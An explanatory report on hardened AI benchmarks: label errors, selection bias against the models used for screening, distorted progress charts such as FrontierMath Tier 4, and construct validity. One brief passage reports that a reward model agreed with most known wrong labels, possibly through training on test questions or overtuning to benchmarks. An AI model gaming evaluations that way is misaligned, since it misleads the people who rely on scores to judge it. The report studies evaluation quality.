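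They applied this to 114 models and 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks, some factual and some asking which of several responses is better. The method flagged 874 questions. Of these, 81% had a wrong label or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the questions it did not flag. Among the 200 most suspicious, 95% had wrong labels. Simply ranking questions by how many of the ten best models disagree with the key did nearly as well, with wrong labels in 91.5% of the top 200, so a team without statistical software could get most of the benefit. Counting disagreement among all the models did worse (73.5%), because weak models also disagree with correct keys.

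These percentages probably make the method look somewhat better than it is. The check used GPT-5.4 to combine the judgments of several strong models on which labels were wrong. The method also depends on strong models, so both would share any mistake that such models have in common. Land and Bikel also note that a low upper limit can mean that a question is too hard even for the best models. A question with a tempting wrong answer could produce the same pattern as a wrong key. If a builder automatically deleted every flagged question, the benchmark would lose some of the questions that expose a weakness the best models share. People should therefore review flagged questions before removing them.

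Land and Bikel read through flagged questions and found that many of the errors had mechanical causes. In one question, about business etiquette in Japan, the answer marked as better says that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. The researchers blame an automatic judge that favoured longer answers. Other errors came from older benchmarks. A mistake in GSM8K, for example, can reappear in every later test that reuses the question.

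Known errors in the labels can also point to problems in how a model was trained. Reward models score answers, and developers use those scores in training. One reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the wrong labels that the researchers had detected in the preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for similar models. A model that judged answers well should not agree with so many wrong labels. It may have seen the questions in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to these benchmarks, but we can't tell which from its answers alone.

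The method compares strong models with weak ones, so Land and Bikel had to set aside the questions on which all the language models gave the same answer. This limitation matters particularly for hardened benchmarks, because a strict failure screen leaves many questions that every model gets wrong. Builders should therefore run the check on the full pool of questions before screening it, and have people verify the questions that no model answers correctly.

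## Does a hardened benchmark still rank models fairly?

A benchmark with correct labels can still be unfair if its questions were chosen based on one model's mistakes. This puts that model at a disadvantage, and the size of the disadvantage depends on why it made those mistakes.

### Two equally good models

Suppose models A and B each have a 20% chance of missing any of 1,000 questions, and their errors are independent. The benchmark's builders run A once and keep only the questions it misses, about 200. A's recorded score on the new benchmark is 0%, while B scores about 80%. If the builders run A again, it also scores about 80%, because these questions are no harder than the rest.

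The result is different if A misses some questions every time, or if B misses the same ones:

| How the models make errors | A, recorded run (%) | A, run again (%) | B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at random | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| A always misses the same 200, B errs at random | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Both always miss the same 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A always misses 100 and errs at random on one in nine of the rest, B errs at random | 0 | 44 | 80 |
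| Both always miss the same 100 and err at random on one in nine of the rest | 0 | 44 | 44 |

Regression to the mean is the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one, because the luck that contributed to the extreme result is unlikely to repeat. It accounts for all of A's improvement on the second run. It may also be one reason the rewritten AMO-Bench problems turned out easier than the originals.

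Selection bias against the adversary model, A, is its disadvantage relative to equally good models because its own failures decided which questions stayed. In the first case, the bias is 80 points if the builders publish A's recorded answers, and running A again removes it. If half of A's errors are persistent and B doesn't share them, A still scores 36 points below B on a second run. If B does share them, the two models score the same on the second run, and the benchmark is harder for both, as its builders want.

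Models' errors on Humanity's Last Exam seem largely shared and persistent. The screening models still scored below 10% when Phan and colleagues ran them again, and Grok 2, which had no part in the screening, did no better than most of them. But the exam is a poor guide to whether o3-mini is better than o1. o3-mini scored about five points higher at its high setting, but contributors had to find questions that o1 got wrong. Some of the gap may come from this selection bias, and some from o3-mini answering only the text questions.

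Chance probably mattered more on ARCH-B, since the screening models did much better on the finished benchmark than they had on the same questions during screening.

### Eighteen adversaries, four datasets

Phang and colleagues ran the main controlled study of this bias, filtering the same four evaluation sets with many different adversaries. The sets were SNLI; MNLI, a similar collection of sentence pairs; and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. The 18 models had up to 1.5 billion parameters and included several versions of BERT, RoBERTa and the newer DeBERTa.

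AFLite normally filters a whole dataset before the split into training and test items, so the researchers had to adapt it. They trained its simple classifiers on only the training items, then removed every evaluation item that at least 75% of the classifiers got right, with no limit on the number removed per round.

They then trained separate copies of all 18 models on the full training data and tested every model on every filtered set, averaging the results over three training runs and three filtering runs. No copy was tested on items it had filtered itself, so chance variation in one run could not have produced a large handicap. If a model did unusually badly on items filtered by another copy of the same pretrained model, both copies had probably inherited a weakness from pretraining.

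Filtering with stronger adversaries lowered scores for nearly all the models. Most scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but when the strongest DeBERTa was the adversary, none scored above 45%, and guessing would score 33%. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, most models stayed well above chance. The weakest models' scores rose slightly on three of the four datasets as the adversaries became stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak adversaries leave behind items where crude rules of thumb fail and weak models do worse than guessing, and that strong adversaries filter those items out.

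The models' ranking depended on the adversary used for filtering. Filtering MNLI and SNLI with the strongest adversaries scrambled the ranking. On the two common-sense tests, the better models still tended to rank near the top, but their exact order changed from one adversary to another.

To measure the bias directly, the researchers compared each model's rank on the full set with its rank on the set filtered using its own pretrained version. No model's rank improved, and almost every model fell, usually by several places. Only the weakest models, which had no room to fall, kept their rank.

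### What the annotators thought of the remaining items

The MNLI and SNLI items each have labels from five crowd workers, and an item entered the dataset only if at least three of them agreed. The researchers could therefore check how much people had disagreed about the items that survived. The table gives the average share of workers who chose the official label, in percent:

| Items | MNLI | SNLI |
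|---|---|---|
| Full set | 88.5 | 88.1 |
| Left after filtering with BERT-Base | 81.3 | 79.2 |
| Left after filtering with RoBERTa-Large | 75.4 | 75.0 |
| Left after filtering with the strongest DeBERTa | 73.2 | 73.2 |
| Removed by the strongest DeBERTa in the first round | 90.6 | 89.6 |

An average of 73.2% indicates a lot of disagreement, since three of the five workers had to agree and the lowest possible average is therefore 60%. About 3.7 workers out of five chose the official label, compared with 4.4 in the full set. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. In each case, a comparison of models depends heavily on items that people disagreed on, and a model gets no credit for agreeing with a reasonable minority. The researchers suggest collecting more human labels for such items and asking models to predict how people's answers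 divide, instead of scoring them against the majority's choice.

### How much can noise explain?

Phang and colleagues suggest that the rankings could change without any bias against particular models. A strong adversary removes most of the items that any of the models can answer, so scores on the rest move towards chance and differ mainly by luck. The scores on MNLI and SNLI support this explanation. With eighteen scores spread between 35% and 45%, neighbouring scores are on average about 0.6 points apart, while the standard error of a 40% score on 1,000 items is about 1.5 points. Neighbouring models would therefore often change places on a new sample of items.

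But noise doesn't explain how models ranked on items filtered with their own pretrained versions. If luck had reordered the models, those near the top would have tended to fall and those near the bottom to rise, but none rose.

Adversarial NLI provides further evidence. Phang and colleagues trained models on SNLI and MNLI and tested them on its pairs, which people had written to fool BERT and RoBERTa. On the second and third rounds, most models did about as well as guessing, which gets about a third of the pairs right, and only the largest DeBERTa models did better. RoBERTa-Large, the adversary in both rounds, scored well below guessing, so it was consistently choosing wrong answers. This was a new copy of the model, so the weakness belonged to RoBERTa in general and not just to the copies that the writers had faced.

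There is less evidence on human-written questions than on filtering, because only two of the 18 models had served as adversaries for the datasets tested. The study is also old. Most of its models were built to classify text, and it did not include GPT-3 or any later chat model.

### Why joining the panel can't help a model

Benchmark builders now usually screen questions with a panel of several models and drop those that enough of the models answer correctly. Li (2026) proves in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* that joining such a panel can never raise a model's score if the benchmark reuses the screening answers for scoring.

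The proof is easiest to follow with the rule used for MMLU-Pro, which removed a question if more than four of eight models answered it correctly. Suppose seven of the models are fixed, and the eighth is either model M or an outside model. Whatever the eighth model answers, the question stays if three or fewer of the seven are right and is removed if five or more are right. If exactly four are right, the question stays if the eighth model gets it wrong and is removed if it gets it right. Using M instead of the outside model can therefore add to the benchmark only questions that M got wrong, and remove only questions that M got right.

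Let *s* be M's score on the questions kept when the outside model has the eighth place. Let *e* be the number of questions that M's presence adds, *l* the number that it removes, and *N* the number kept with M on the panel. Then M's penalty is

penalty = (e × s + l × (1 − s)) / N

Neither term can be negative, so M's score can only fall or stay the same. Suppose the builders keep 500 questions when the outside model is on the panel, and M answers 200 of them correctly, or 40%. Putting M on the panel removes 20 questions that it solved and adds 20 that it failed, so M now answers 180 correctly, or 36%. The formula gives the same penalty of four points: (20 × 0.4 + 20 × 0.6) / 500.

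To estimate the penalty, Li simulated screening on stored results from MMLU and BigCodeBench (a set of 1,140 programming tasks), drawing panels at random from the models with results. With eight models on the panel, a member lost 4.1 points on BigCodeBench and 6.5 on MMLU. The penalty on BigCodeBench was roughly 35 points divided by the number of models on the panel, and with 96 models it was 0.4 points. On MMLU it fell more slowly as the panel grew and was still 1.0 point with 64 models.

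A four-point penalty is small compared with the drops that hardening usually causes, but it can decide a close ranking. The top five models on Humanity's First Exam, for instance, are only 2.2 points apart on single tries.

### The part that remains on new answers

The proof doesn't cover answers that weren't used in the screening, such as those from a second run. BigCodeBench allows a similar measurement because it states each task twice, once with a detailed description inside the code and once as a short instruction. When Li screened with eight models' answers to one version and scored their answers to the other, panel members lost 1.2 points instead of 4.1. Across panels of 4 to 64 models, between 31% and 34% of the penalty remained.

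This resembles the invented case in which only some of A's errors are persistent. About a third of the penalty came from weaknesses that showed up in both versions of a task. The other two-thirds depended on the particular answers, but that part wasn't necessarily all luck, since a model may reliably fail one wording and solve the other.

The bias also extends to related models. Li compared eight-model panels that had four models from one family with panels that had only one, keeping average skill about the same. Other members of that family, which had no part in the screening, scored 0.66 points lower with the concentrated panel (95% interval 0.51 to 0.80), relative to unrelated models of similar skill. The effect was statistically clear in six of the seven families tested. It is unclear whether larger panels would remove it. With 16 models, Li could test only the Qwen family, where the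 estimate was 0.40 points and not clearly different from zero.

### What happened on MMLU-Pro

MMLU-Pro is an example of a concentrated panel, since four of its eight screening models belonged to the Llama 2 family. Li identified 6,580 of MMLU's 14,042 original questions that remain in MMLU-Pro and looked up older results on them, which were available for five of the eight screening models. On average, those five models lost 1.68 points more on the remaining questions than unrelated models of similar overall accuracy.

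Individual models differed widely from the average. Llama-2-13b lost 5.4 points more than comparable models, and Llama-2-7b lost 2.0 more. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B each lost about one point more, while Yi-6B did about a point better than its comparison group. On MMLU-Pro's own version of the questions, with up to ten options, the average gap for six screening models was similar, at 1.57 points. But about 14% of randomly chosen groups of unrelated models showed a gap at least that large, so this result is much weaker evidence.

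Li also counted how often two models changed order between the full MMLU and the questions that remain in MMLU-Pro. Among the five screening models and 70 unrelated ones, 261 of 2,775 pairs (9%) changed order. With random selections of the same number of questions, between 16 and 39 pairs did. However, none of these reversals was statistically significant after Li corrected for the number of pairs.

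Most of the changes in order seem to have come from noise near the guessing level, as Phang and colleagues had suggested for their own results. The 31 unrelated models that scored below 40% on the full MMLU scored between 24% and 27% on the remaining questions, where guessing earns 25%. When Li counted only models that scored at least 30% on those questions, 7 of 595 pairs changed order, no more than with a random selection.

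The Llama 2 family is an exception. After Li added 79 models that other developers had derived from the screening models, 36 reversals were statistically clear. In all 36, the model that fell behind was derived from Llama-2-7b or Llama-2-13b. This is consistent with bias from a concentrated panel but doesn't prove it, because human reviewers removed more questions after the screening, and the published data don't show which questions were removed at which stage.

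BigCodeBench-Hard, which contains 148 of BigCodeBench's tasks, shows no such effect. One of its selection rules keeps only tasks solved by fewer than half of a panel. On these 148 tasks, 935 of 11,628 pairs of models changed order, which is within the range of 615 to 975 for random selections of 148 tasks. A small benchmark can therefore reorder many models even if its builders chose the questions without bias.

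### Are current models affected?

Li's paper is recent, but it includes many older models, and its simulations used random panels, whereas benchmark builders choose theirs. There appears to be no comparable experiment on the leading models of 2026, and no controlled test of a benchmark screened entirely with one company's models.

Humanity's First Exam shows why such a test would be useful. Google DeepMind's team screened the original prompts with two Google models, two Anthropic models and one from OpenAI, then added one more from Google and one more from Anthropic to screen the variants. A prompt could enter the exam if any of these models failed it once, so Google and Anthropic each had three models whose failures could bring in a prompt, while OpenAI had only one. In the published ranking, OpenAI has three of the top four models, and the best Anthropic model is ninth.

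This order may simply reflect skill. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.4 points on single tries, several times the family effect that Li measured, although the screening rules differ. The screening models' own scores don't show whether there was bias either, because newer models would probably do better even without it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was on the panel, scored 60.0% on the finished exam, and its successor Sonnet 5, which was not, scored 66.6%. GPT-5.5 scored 84.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, also not on the panel, scored 87.2%.

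Much of the exam's difficulty seems to be shared across models. In 122 families of prompts, at least two of the 18 ranked models failed, and in 83 of those families, a single prompt accounted for at least half of all the failed tries. But Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that answers from the models they ranked influenced the final audit and the choice of which variant to drop. A direct test would check whether a company's newer models do unusually badly on prompts that entered the exam only because that company's earlier models failed them.

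When a model helps to write the questions, the bias can instead favour that model. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) had language models produce test material for machine translation and grade the results. Relative to what the other models' tests indicated, each model ranked itself first. Both the writing and the grading contributed to the bias. The study suggests that a model writes with habits that it handles better than its competitors do, especially in languages for which it had little training data. A benchmark that one model both writes and screens could thus favour that model through the writing and penalise it through the screening, and the final score would not show which effect was larger.

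### Remedies and their costs

The most common remedy is to screen with several models from different developers, as Parikh and García del Castillo y López did for ARCH-B with one model from each of four companies. A larger panel makes each member's own penalty smaller, but it costs more to run. If an item is kept only when every model fails it, adding models also raises the share of wrong labels. Phang and colleagues point out that combining adversaries would not fix the problem of items on which people disagree, because all their adversaries left too many of them. Adding models also doesn't help much if most of them are related. On BigCodeBench, the extra penalty from having relatives on the panel was at most 0.25 points, but it didn't shrink as the panel grew.

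Builders can also leave the screening models out of the ranking. Phang and colleagues give similar advice when they caution against using the adversary to measure how hard a benchmark is. This matters little once the screening models are out of date, but when the benchmark is released, they are often the models readers want to compare. Models derived from them also stay in the ranking. In the MMLU results that Li used, 79 such models would remain after the five screening models were removed.

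Running the screening models again takes little compute and removes the bias that comes from bad luck, but not the bias that comes from persistent weaknesses. Filtering out luck earlier, by keeping only questions that a model fails repeatedly, can make the remaining bias worse. In the invented case where A always misses 100 questions and errs at random on one in nine of the other 900, requiring A to fail twice keeps the same 100 questions but only about 11 of the others. On a further run A scores about 9% and B still scores 80%, so the gap between two equally good models grows from 36 points to 71.

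A more thorough solution is to screen questions with one group of models and rank another. Li describes a 2026 experiment in which Zheng and Yang split the developers into two halves, used the results of one half's models to choose questions, and scored the other half's models. No model then affects its own score, but the ranking covers only half the models at a time, and those models may still be related to the ones used to choose the questions. Even then, the choice of questions can affect the ranking. When Zheng and Yang selected questions on which different model families performed most alike, nearly tied models from different families changed order more often than with comparable random selections.

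Builders can also publish the score on the full pool next to the score on the filtered one. For A and B, this would show that both models answer 80% of the questions and that the gap on the hardened benchmark came from the selection. Reporting both scores requires running every model on questions that no longer separate the best ones, and publishing or at least storing everything the filter removed. Li recommends that builders also name the models on the panel, state the exact rule and release each model's result on each question, so that others can recalculate the ranking with a different panel.

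Scoring models on the full pool of questions is straightforward for a filtered dataset like MMLU but much harder when people write questions meant to make a model fail. For Humanity's Last Exam, the closest thing to a full pool is the more than 70,000 attempts that contributors made. Most of these never reached a reviewer, so a score on all of them would include many questions that nobody had checked.

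## How do harder benchmarks change the apparent speed of progress?

Choosing questions that older models got wrong also distorts comparisons over time. In a hypothetical case, two models, A and B, are equally good, but the benchmark's builders keep only the questions that A got wrong, so A scores 0% and B scores about 80%. If B came out a year after A, a chart of the scores would show an 80-point gain even though B was no better than A. Even without this bias, the same improvement can look large on one benchmark and tiny on another, depending on how hard the questions are for the models.

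### The same gain on easy and hard questions

Item response theory, the method behind AdvScore and Land and Bikel's audit, shows why. In its simplest form, a model with ability *a* answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. Suppose a new model raises ability from 1 to 2. On easy questions, with a difficulty of −2, accuracy rises from 95% to 98%, a gain of 3 points. On questions near the models' level, with a difficulty of 1.5, it rises from 38% to 62%, a gain of 24 points. On very hard questions, with a difficulty of 5, it rises from 2% to 5%, also a gain of 3 points.

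The table below applies the formula to two imaginary benchmarks over eight years in which the best model's ability rises by one unit a year. All questions on the old benchmark have a difficulty of 0, and all questions on the new one have a difficulty of 5.

| Year | Ability | Old benchmark (%) | New benchmark (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 88 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 95 | 12 |
| 4 | 4 | 98 | 27 |
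| 5 | 5 | 99 | 50 |
| 6 | 6 | over 99 | 73 |
| 7 | 7 | over 99 | 88 |
| 8 | 8 | over 99 | 95 |

Scores on the new benchmark start low, rise steeply and then flatten, even though progress is steady throughout. In the first year, the new benchmark shows almost none of the progress, with scores rising by 3 points compared with 15 on the old one. From year 4 to year 6, scores on the new benchmark rise by 46 points, which looks like a breakthrough.

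A score near zero is also a poor guide to when scores will start rising steeply. On a test of 48 equally hard questions, a model four units below their difficulty would solve about one on average, and a model six units below would solve about 0.1. Both could easily score zero, but if models improve by one unit a year, the second model is two years behind the first.

Real benchmarks mix easy and hard questions, which makes the rise more gradual. Hardening often narrows the mix. Suppose half the questions in a pool have a difficulty of −2 and half have a difficulty of 1.5. The same rise in ability from 1 to 2 lifts the score on the whole pool from 67% to 80%. If the builders drop the easy half, it lifts the score from 38% to 62%, almost twice the gain. The hardened test separates the two models more clearly, but its steeper curve does not mean that models are improving faster.

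An early result on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of research-level mathematics problems, shows how people can misread a steep rise in scores. When the benchmark came out in November 2024, leading models scored below 2%, and OpenAI soon reported about 25% for its o3 model. According to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a LessWrong forum post, Epoch AI's lead mathematician inferred from that score that o3 would easily win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The smaller o3-mini later reached 32% with a programming tool but fell far short of that level on olympiad problems. Epoch AI measured only 11% in its own run of o3-mini, so part of the jump may have come from how OpenAI ran the test.

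### FrontierMath Tier 4 from 5% to 97.6%

The hardest part of FrontierMath, Tier 4, went from almost unsolved to saturated in 14 months. It opened in July 2025 with a best score of about 5%, according to henry (2026) in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Epoch AI suggested on its page of sample problems that some might resist AI for decades. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, which OpenAI rounds to 98% in *GPT-6 Astra*.

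These two figures come from different versions of the benchmark. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven. Two problems are public and don't count towards the score, so models are scored on 48 problems in the original version and 41 in the corrected one. The score of 97.6% is 40 out of 41.

| Model | Original version (%) | Corrected version (%) |
|---|---|---|
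| Grok 4 | 2 | |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13 | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19 | |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38 | |
| GPT-5.5 | 35 | about 75 |
| Claude Fable 5 | | 88 |
| GPT-6 Astra | | 98 |

Comparing GPT-5.5's scores on the original and corrected versions gives an estimate of the correction's effect. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 35.4% on the original (17 of 48). The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* cites Epoch AI for a score of about 75% on the corrected version (about 31 of 41). The model therefore scored about 40 points higher on the corrected version.

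The correction can't account for all of that. If GPT-5.5 had received no credit for any of the 19 faulty problems, removing seven of them would raise its score from 17 out of 48 to 17 out of 41, or 41%. Solving all 12 repaired problems would then bring it to 29 out of 41, or 71%. If, more cautiously, it solved the repaired problems at the same rate as the 29 sound ones, of which it had solved 17, it would gain about seven problems and reach 59%. On these assumptions, the correction raised the score by about 23 percentage points, and by at most 35.

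The true figure may be towards the upper end, because GPT-5.5 was one of two models Epoch AI used to find suspicious problems, and it was probably most likely to spot errors in problems it could solve. The remaining points probably came from chance and differences in how OpenAI and Epoch AI ran the model. Epoch AI ran its tests on the corrected version at maximum reasoning effort.

### When wrong labels hide progress

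The points that GPT-5.5 gained from the correction reflect real ability. Before June 2026, it presumably either could have solved many of those problems if they had been stated correctly, or had solved them without receiving credit. If none of the 19 faulty problems could earn a point, the highest possible score on the original version was about 60%.

Such a ceiling makes progress look slow as models approach it. On the easier Tiers 1 to 3, where errors affected 43% of the problems, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50.0% and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 52.4%. The highest achievable score may have been only a little higher, so the small gain may not mean that progress was levelling off. After Epoch AI corrected the problems, Claude Fable 5 scored 87%. A chart that joins the two versions therefore understates progress before the correction and overstates it when the correction occurs.

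Correcting the wrong labels mainly changes when the progress seems to have happened, and makes much less difference to the total rise over the 14 months. A model that scores 5% solves two or three of 48 problems. If it solved repaired problems as often as sound ones, it would have scored about 8% on the corrected version, and the rise on a consistent test would be from roughly 8% to 98%.

### Selection, familiarity and ability

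Three other things could have contributed to the 90-point rise. The first is that Tier 4 problems were chosen partly based on o4-mini's failures, so its score was probably too low when the benchmark opened, and later models did not have this disadvantage. But Grok 4, made by a different company, did no better, scoring 2% in July 2025, although technical errors affected eight of its 48 attempts. Since outside models also scored near zero, this effect probably explains only a few points.

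Familiarity with the problems would be a more serious problem, because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems, along with their solutions. Epoch AI withholds the other 20. If having the 28 problems had helped OpenAI's models, they should do better on those than on the rest. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the withheld problems, though Epoch AI did not find the difference statistically significant. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* notes that GPT-5 Pro had earlier solved eight problems over two runs, five of which were withheld from OpenAI.

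OpenAI has all 290 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 but the solutions to only 237. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others, but this difference was not significant either.

GPT-6 Astra missed only one problem, so it must have done well both on the problems OpenAI had and on the 20 it did not have. Even if all seven removed problems came from those 20, Astra solved at least 12 of the remaining 13. Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, even though Anthropic had no access to the problems through Epoch AI. Familiarity with particular problems therefore seems to explain little of the rise.

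That leaves ability as the main source, though it can improve in two ways. Models may solve new problems, or they may more reliably solve problems they already solved sometimes. Epoch AI tried to separate the two in October 2025 by running GPT-5 32 times on Tiers 1 to 3. It solved 29% of the problems in a single run and 46% at least once across all the runs. Greater reliability alone could have raised its score by 17 points. Doubling the number of runs from one to two raised the share solved at least once by 5.4 points, but doubling it from 16 to 32 added only 1.5.

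On Tier 4, most of the progress came from models solving problems that none had solved before. When the tier opened, models had solved only three of its problems across all their runs, and those solutions relied on correct assumptions that the models had not properly justified. By September 2026, they had solved every problem in the corrected version at least once. According to henry, GPT-6 Astra solved the last one, and the problem's author, Jay Pantone, said its solution was quite close to the intended one, whereas earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts.

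Some of this improvement also came from letting models use more text. In November 2025 Epoch AI raised the limit on how much text a model could read and write while solving a problem tenfold, because models were increasingly reaching it. In Epoch AI's experiment on Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5 scored 25% with the old limit and 29% with the new one. It exceeded the old limit on only 3% of the problems, so part of that gain was probably chance.

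Results on other problems support the view that mathematical ability really improved quickly. First Proof (2026), a project that sets new research problems in each round, gave AI systems ten problems in October 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved seven, and ProofCouncil, a system built on it, solved nine. Both scores were two higher than in the previous round. Ten problems are too few to measure the speed of progress, and one round may be easier than another, but the problems were new, so familiarity with old test questions is unlikely to explain the gains. AI systems also settled several open problems in 2026. In one case, a counterexample found with Claude Fable 5 disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions.

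A harder benchmark has already brought scores back to near zero. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* contains 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check the proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and four other systems solved none.

Selecting only open conjectures works like a very strict failure screen, because it excludes everything that mathematicians or earlier AI systems had already solved. Astra's score of 3% is compatible with its 97.6% on Tier 4, since a model can solve nearly all of one set of problems and almost none of a much harder set. The other four systems all scored zero, so their results don't show any differences between them or how soon any of them might begin to improve.

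### Plotting accuracy by difficulty

If hardening only changes the mix of easy and hard questions, its effect on the score should be reversible. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, tested this on three sets of small images, one of handwritten digits, one of clothing and one of ten kinds of object. They measured an image's difficulty by the share of earlier models that had misclassified it and sorted the images into five difficulty bands.

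They then calculated a model's accuracy in each band. The overall score is the average of these accuracies, weighted by the share of images in each band:

score = Σ (share of images in the band × accuracy in the band)

Suppose a model gets right 90% of easy images and 50% of hard ones. On a test with 70% easy images, it scores 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 50 = 78%. If the test's builders reduce the easy share to 40%, the same model scores 66%. Anyone who knows the two accuracies and the original shares can calculate the 78% without running the original test.

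Mehrbakhsh and colleagues also wanted to know what happens when developers train models on a hardened dataset. They made hardened versions of each dataset, for instance by combining an ordinary sample with an equal number of the hardest remaining images. They trained two kinds of neural network on the ordinary and hardened versions, repeating each experiment 20 times. For the set with ten kinds of object, the average accuracies were:

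| Network | Trained and tested on ordinary images (%) | Trained and tested on hardened images (%) | Trained on hardened, tested on ordinary images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capable network | 77.1 | 69.1 | 76.7 |
| Simpler network | 43.2 | 26.6 | 33.8 |

The more capable network did nearly as well as before on ordinary images, so almost all of its eight-point drop came from the harder test. The simpler network lost about nine points on ordinary images too, so training on the hardened set had made it worse at the original task. The two hardened scores alone would not have shown this difference. In general, training on hardened data improved accuracy on the hardest images but often reduced it on easier ones.

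The weighting method recovered the ordinary scores well. For the more capable network, it gave 76.4%, compared with a measured 76.7%. It was less accurate when the researchers had also changed the mix of image classes. In one such case, it gave 78.8%, compared with a measured 75.0%.

The calculation assumes that the hard items are typical of all items with the same difficulty in the original pool, which limits its use for many hardened benchmarks. A builder who selects images that one classifier gets wrong may choose an unusual kind of hard image, and people who write questions to defeat a model may have no original pool. The method would be most useful for benchmarks made by filtering a large dataset, provided the builders publish the full pool and each model's results on it. The evidence comes from small image classifiers, so it's unclear how well the method would work for current language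 models.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Because each benchmark is informative for only part of its life, a long record of progress has to combine several. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this by treating each benchmark much as item response theory treats a question:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (C − D)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on the benchmark rise with capability, which is high when the questions are about equally difficult. The researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, estimated all three from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks. For example, if some models were tested on both an old and a new benchmark, their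 scores show how much harder the new one is.

The formula determines only relative positions, so the scale fixes the difficulty of WinoGrande, the benchmark that introduced AFLite, at zero and its α at 1. GPT-4 then has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 2.09 and GPT-5 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

Steady growth on this scale can still saturate a benchmark quickly. On a hypothetical benchmark with an α of 5, an increase of 0.55 units in one year around the middle of the curve would raise the score from 20% to 80%.

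The scale can also be used to test whether progress has sped up. Ho and colleagues found that the rate nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This finding is suggestive but uncertain, because when they ran the same procedure on simulated data with no acceleration, they still detected one 38% of the time on average. The data also end with models from 2025, so the result doesn't cover progress since then.

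Putting benchmarks on a common scale doesn't remove their problems. The formula assumes that a perfect model scores 100%, so if wrong labels limit the score to 60%, the method will tend to count the missing 40 points as difficulty or as a lack of capability. Ho and colleagues also think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had yet scored well on them. Hardened benchmarks are especially prone to both problems. Including many benchmarks reduces the effect of any single faulty one, but would not help much if most had the same fault.

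A more basic limitation is that the method gives each model only one capability number. Claude models did better than the method predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Epoch AI now publishes a regularly updated version of the scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses different units. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra has the highest overall score, 166, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra scores 170 on mathematics alone but 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167.

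## Does a harder benchmark still measure the intended skill?

A chart of progress means little if hardening the benchmark has changed what its questions test. Hardening can reduce construct validity by removing part of the skill from the test or by adding difficulty unrelated to the skill.

### Bowman and Dahl's argument

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argued that collecting questions that current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. They use "adversarial filtering" broadly, to include questions that people write against a model. Their argument has three premises:

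1. A filter keeps the questions that a particular model gets wrong.
2. If that model has mastered a skill, few questions on it survive, even if the task requires the skill.
3. A valid test of a task covers all the skills that the task requires.

It follows that the remaining questions may no longer test the task.

Suppose a reading test has 1,000 questions, 100 on each of ten skills, such as following pronouns, understanding negation and comparing quantities. Model A answers every question on seven of the skills and 40% of those on the other three, so it scores 82%. The builders keep only the 180 questions that A got wrong, and the seven mastered skills disappear from the test. Two later models then take both versions (accuracy in percent):

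| Model | Seven removed skills | Three remaining skills | Full test | Filtered test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 95 | 50 | 81.5 | 50 |
| C | 50 | 70 | 56 | 70 |

B is clearly the better reader, but C wins on the filtered test.

Real filters are often milder than this one. AFLite leaves many items that a trained model answers correctly, and Humanity's First Exam, Google DeepMind's test of questions that most people find easy, admitted a prompt if any one of several models failed it. ImageNet-A's filter, however, kept only failures. There is also more evidence that filters reduce a mastered skill's share of the test than that they remove the skill entirely. MMLU-Pro's filter removed a much larger share of the business questions than of the maths questions, so business lost much of its weight but stayed in the test. A model usually still makes some mistakes on a skill it has largely mastered,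 but these may be on odd or ambiguous questions that represent the skill poorly.

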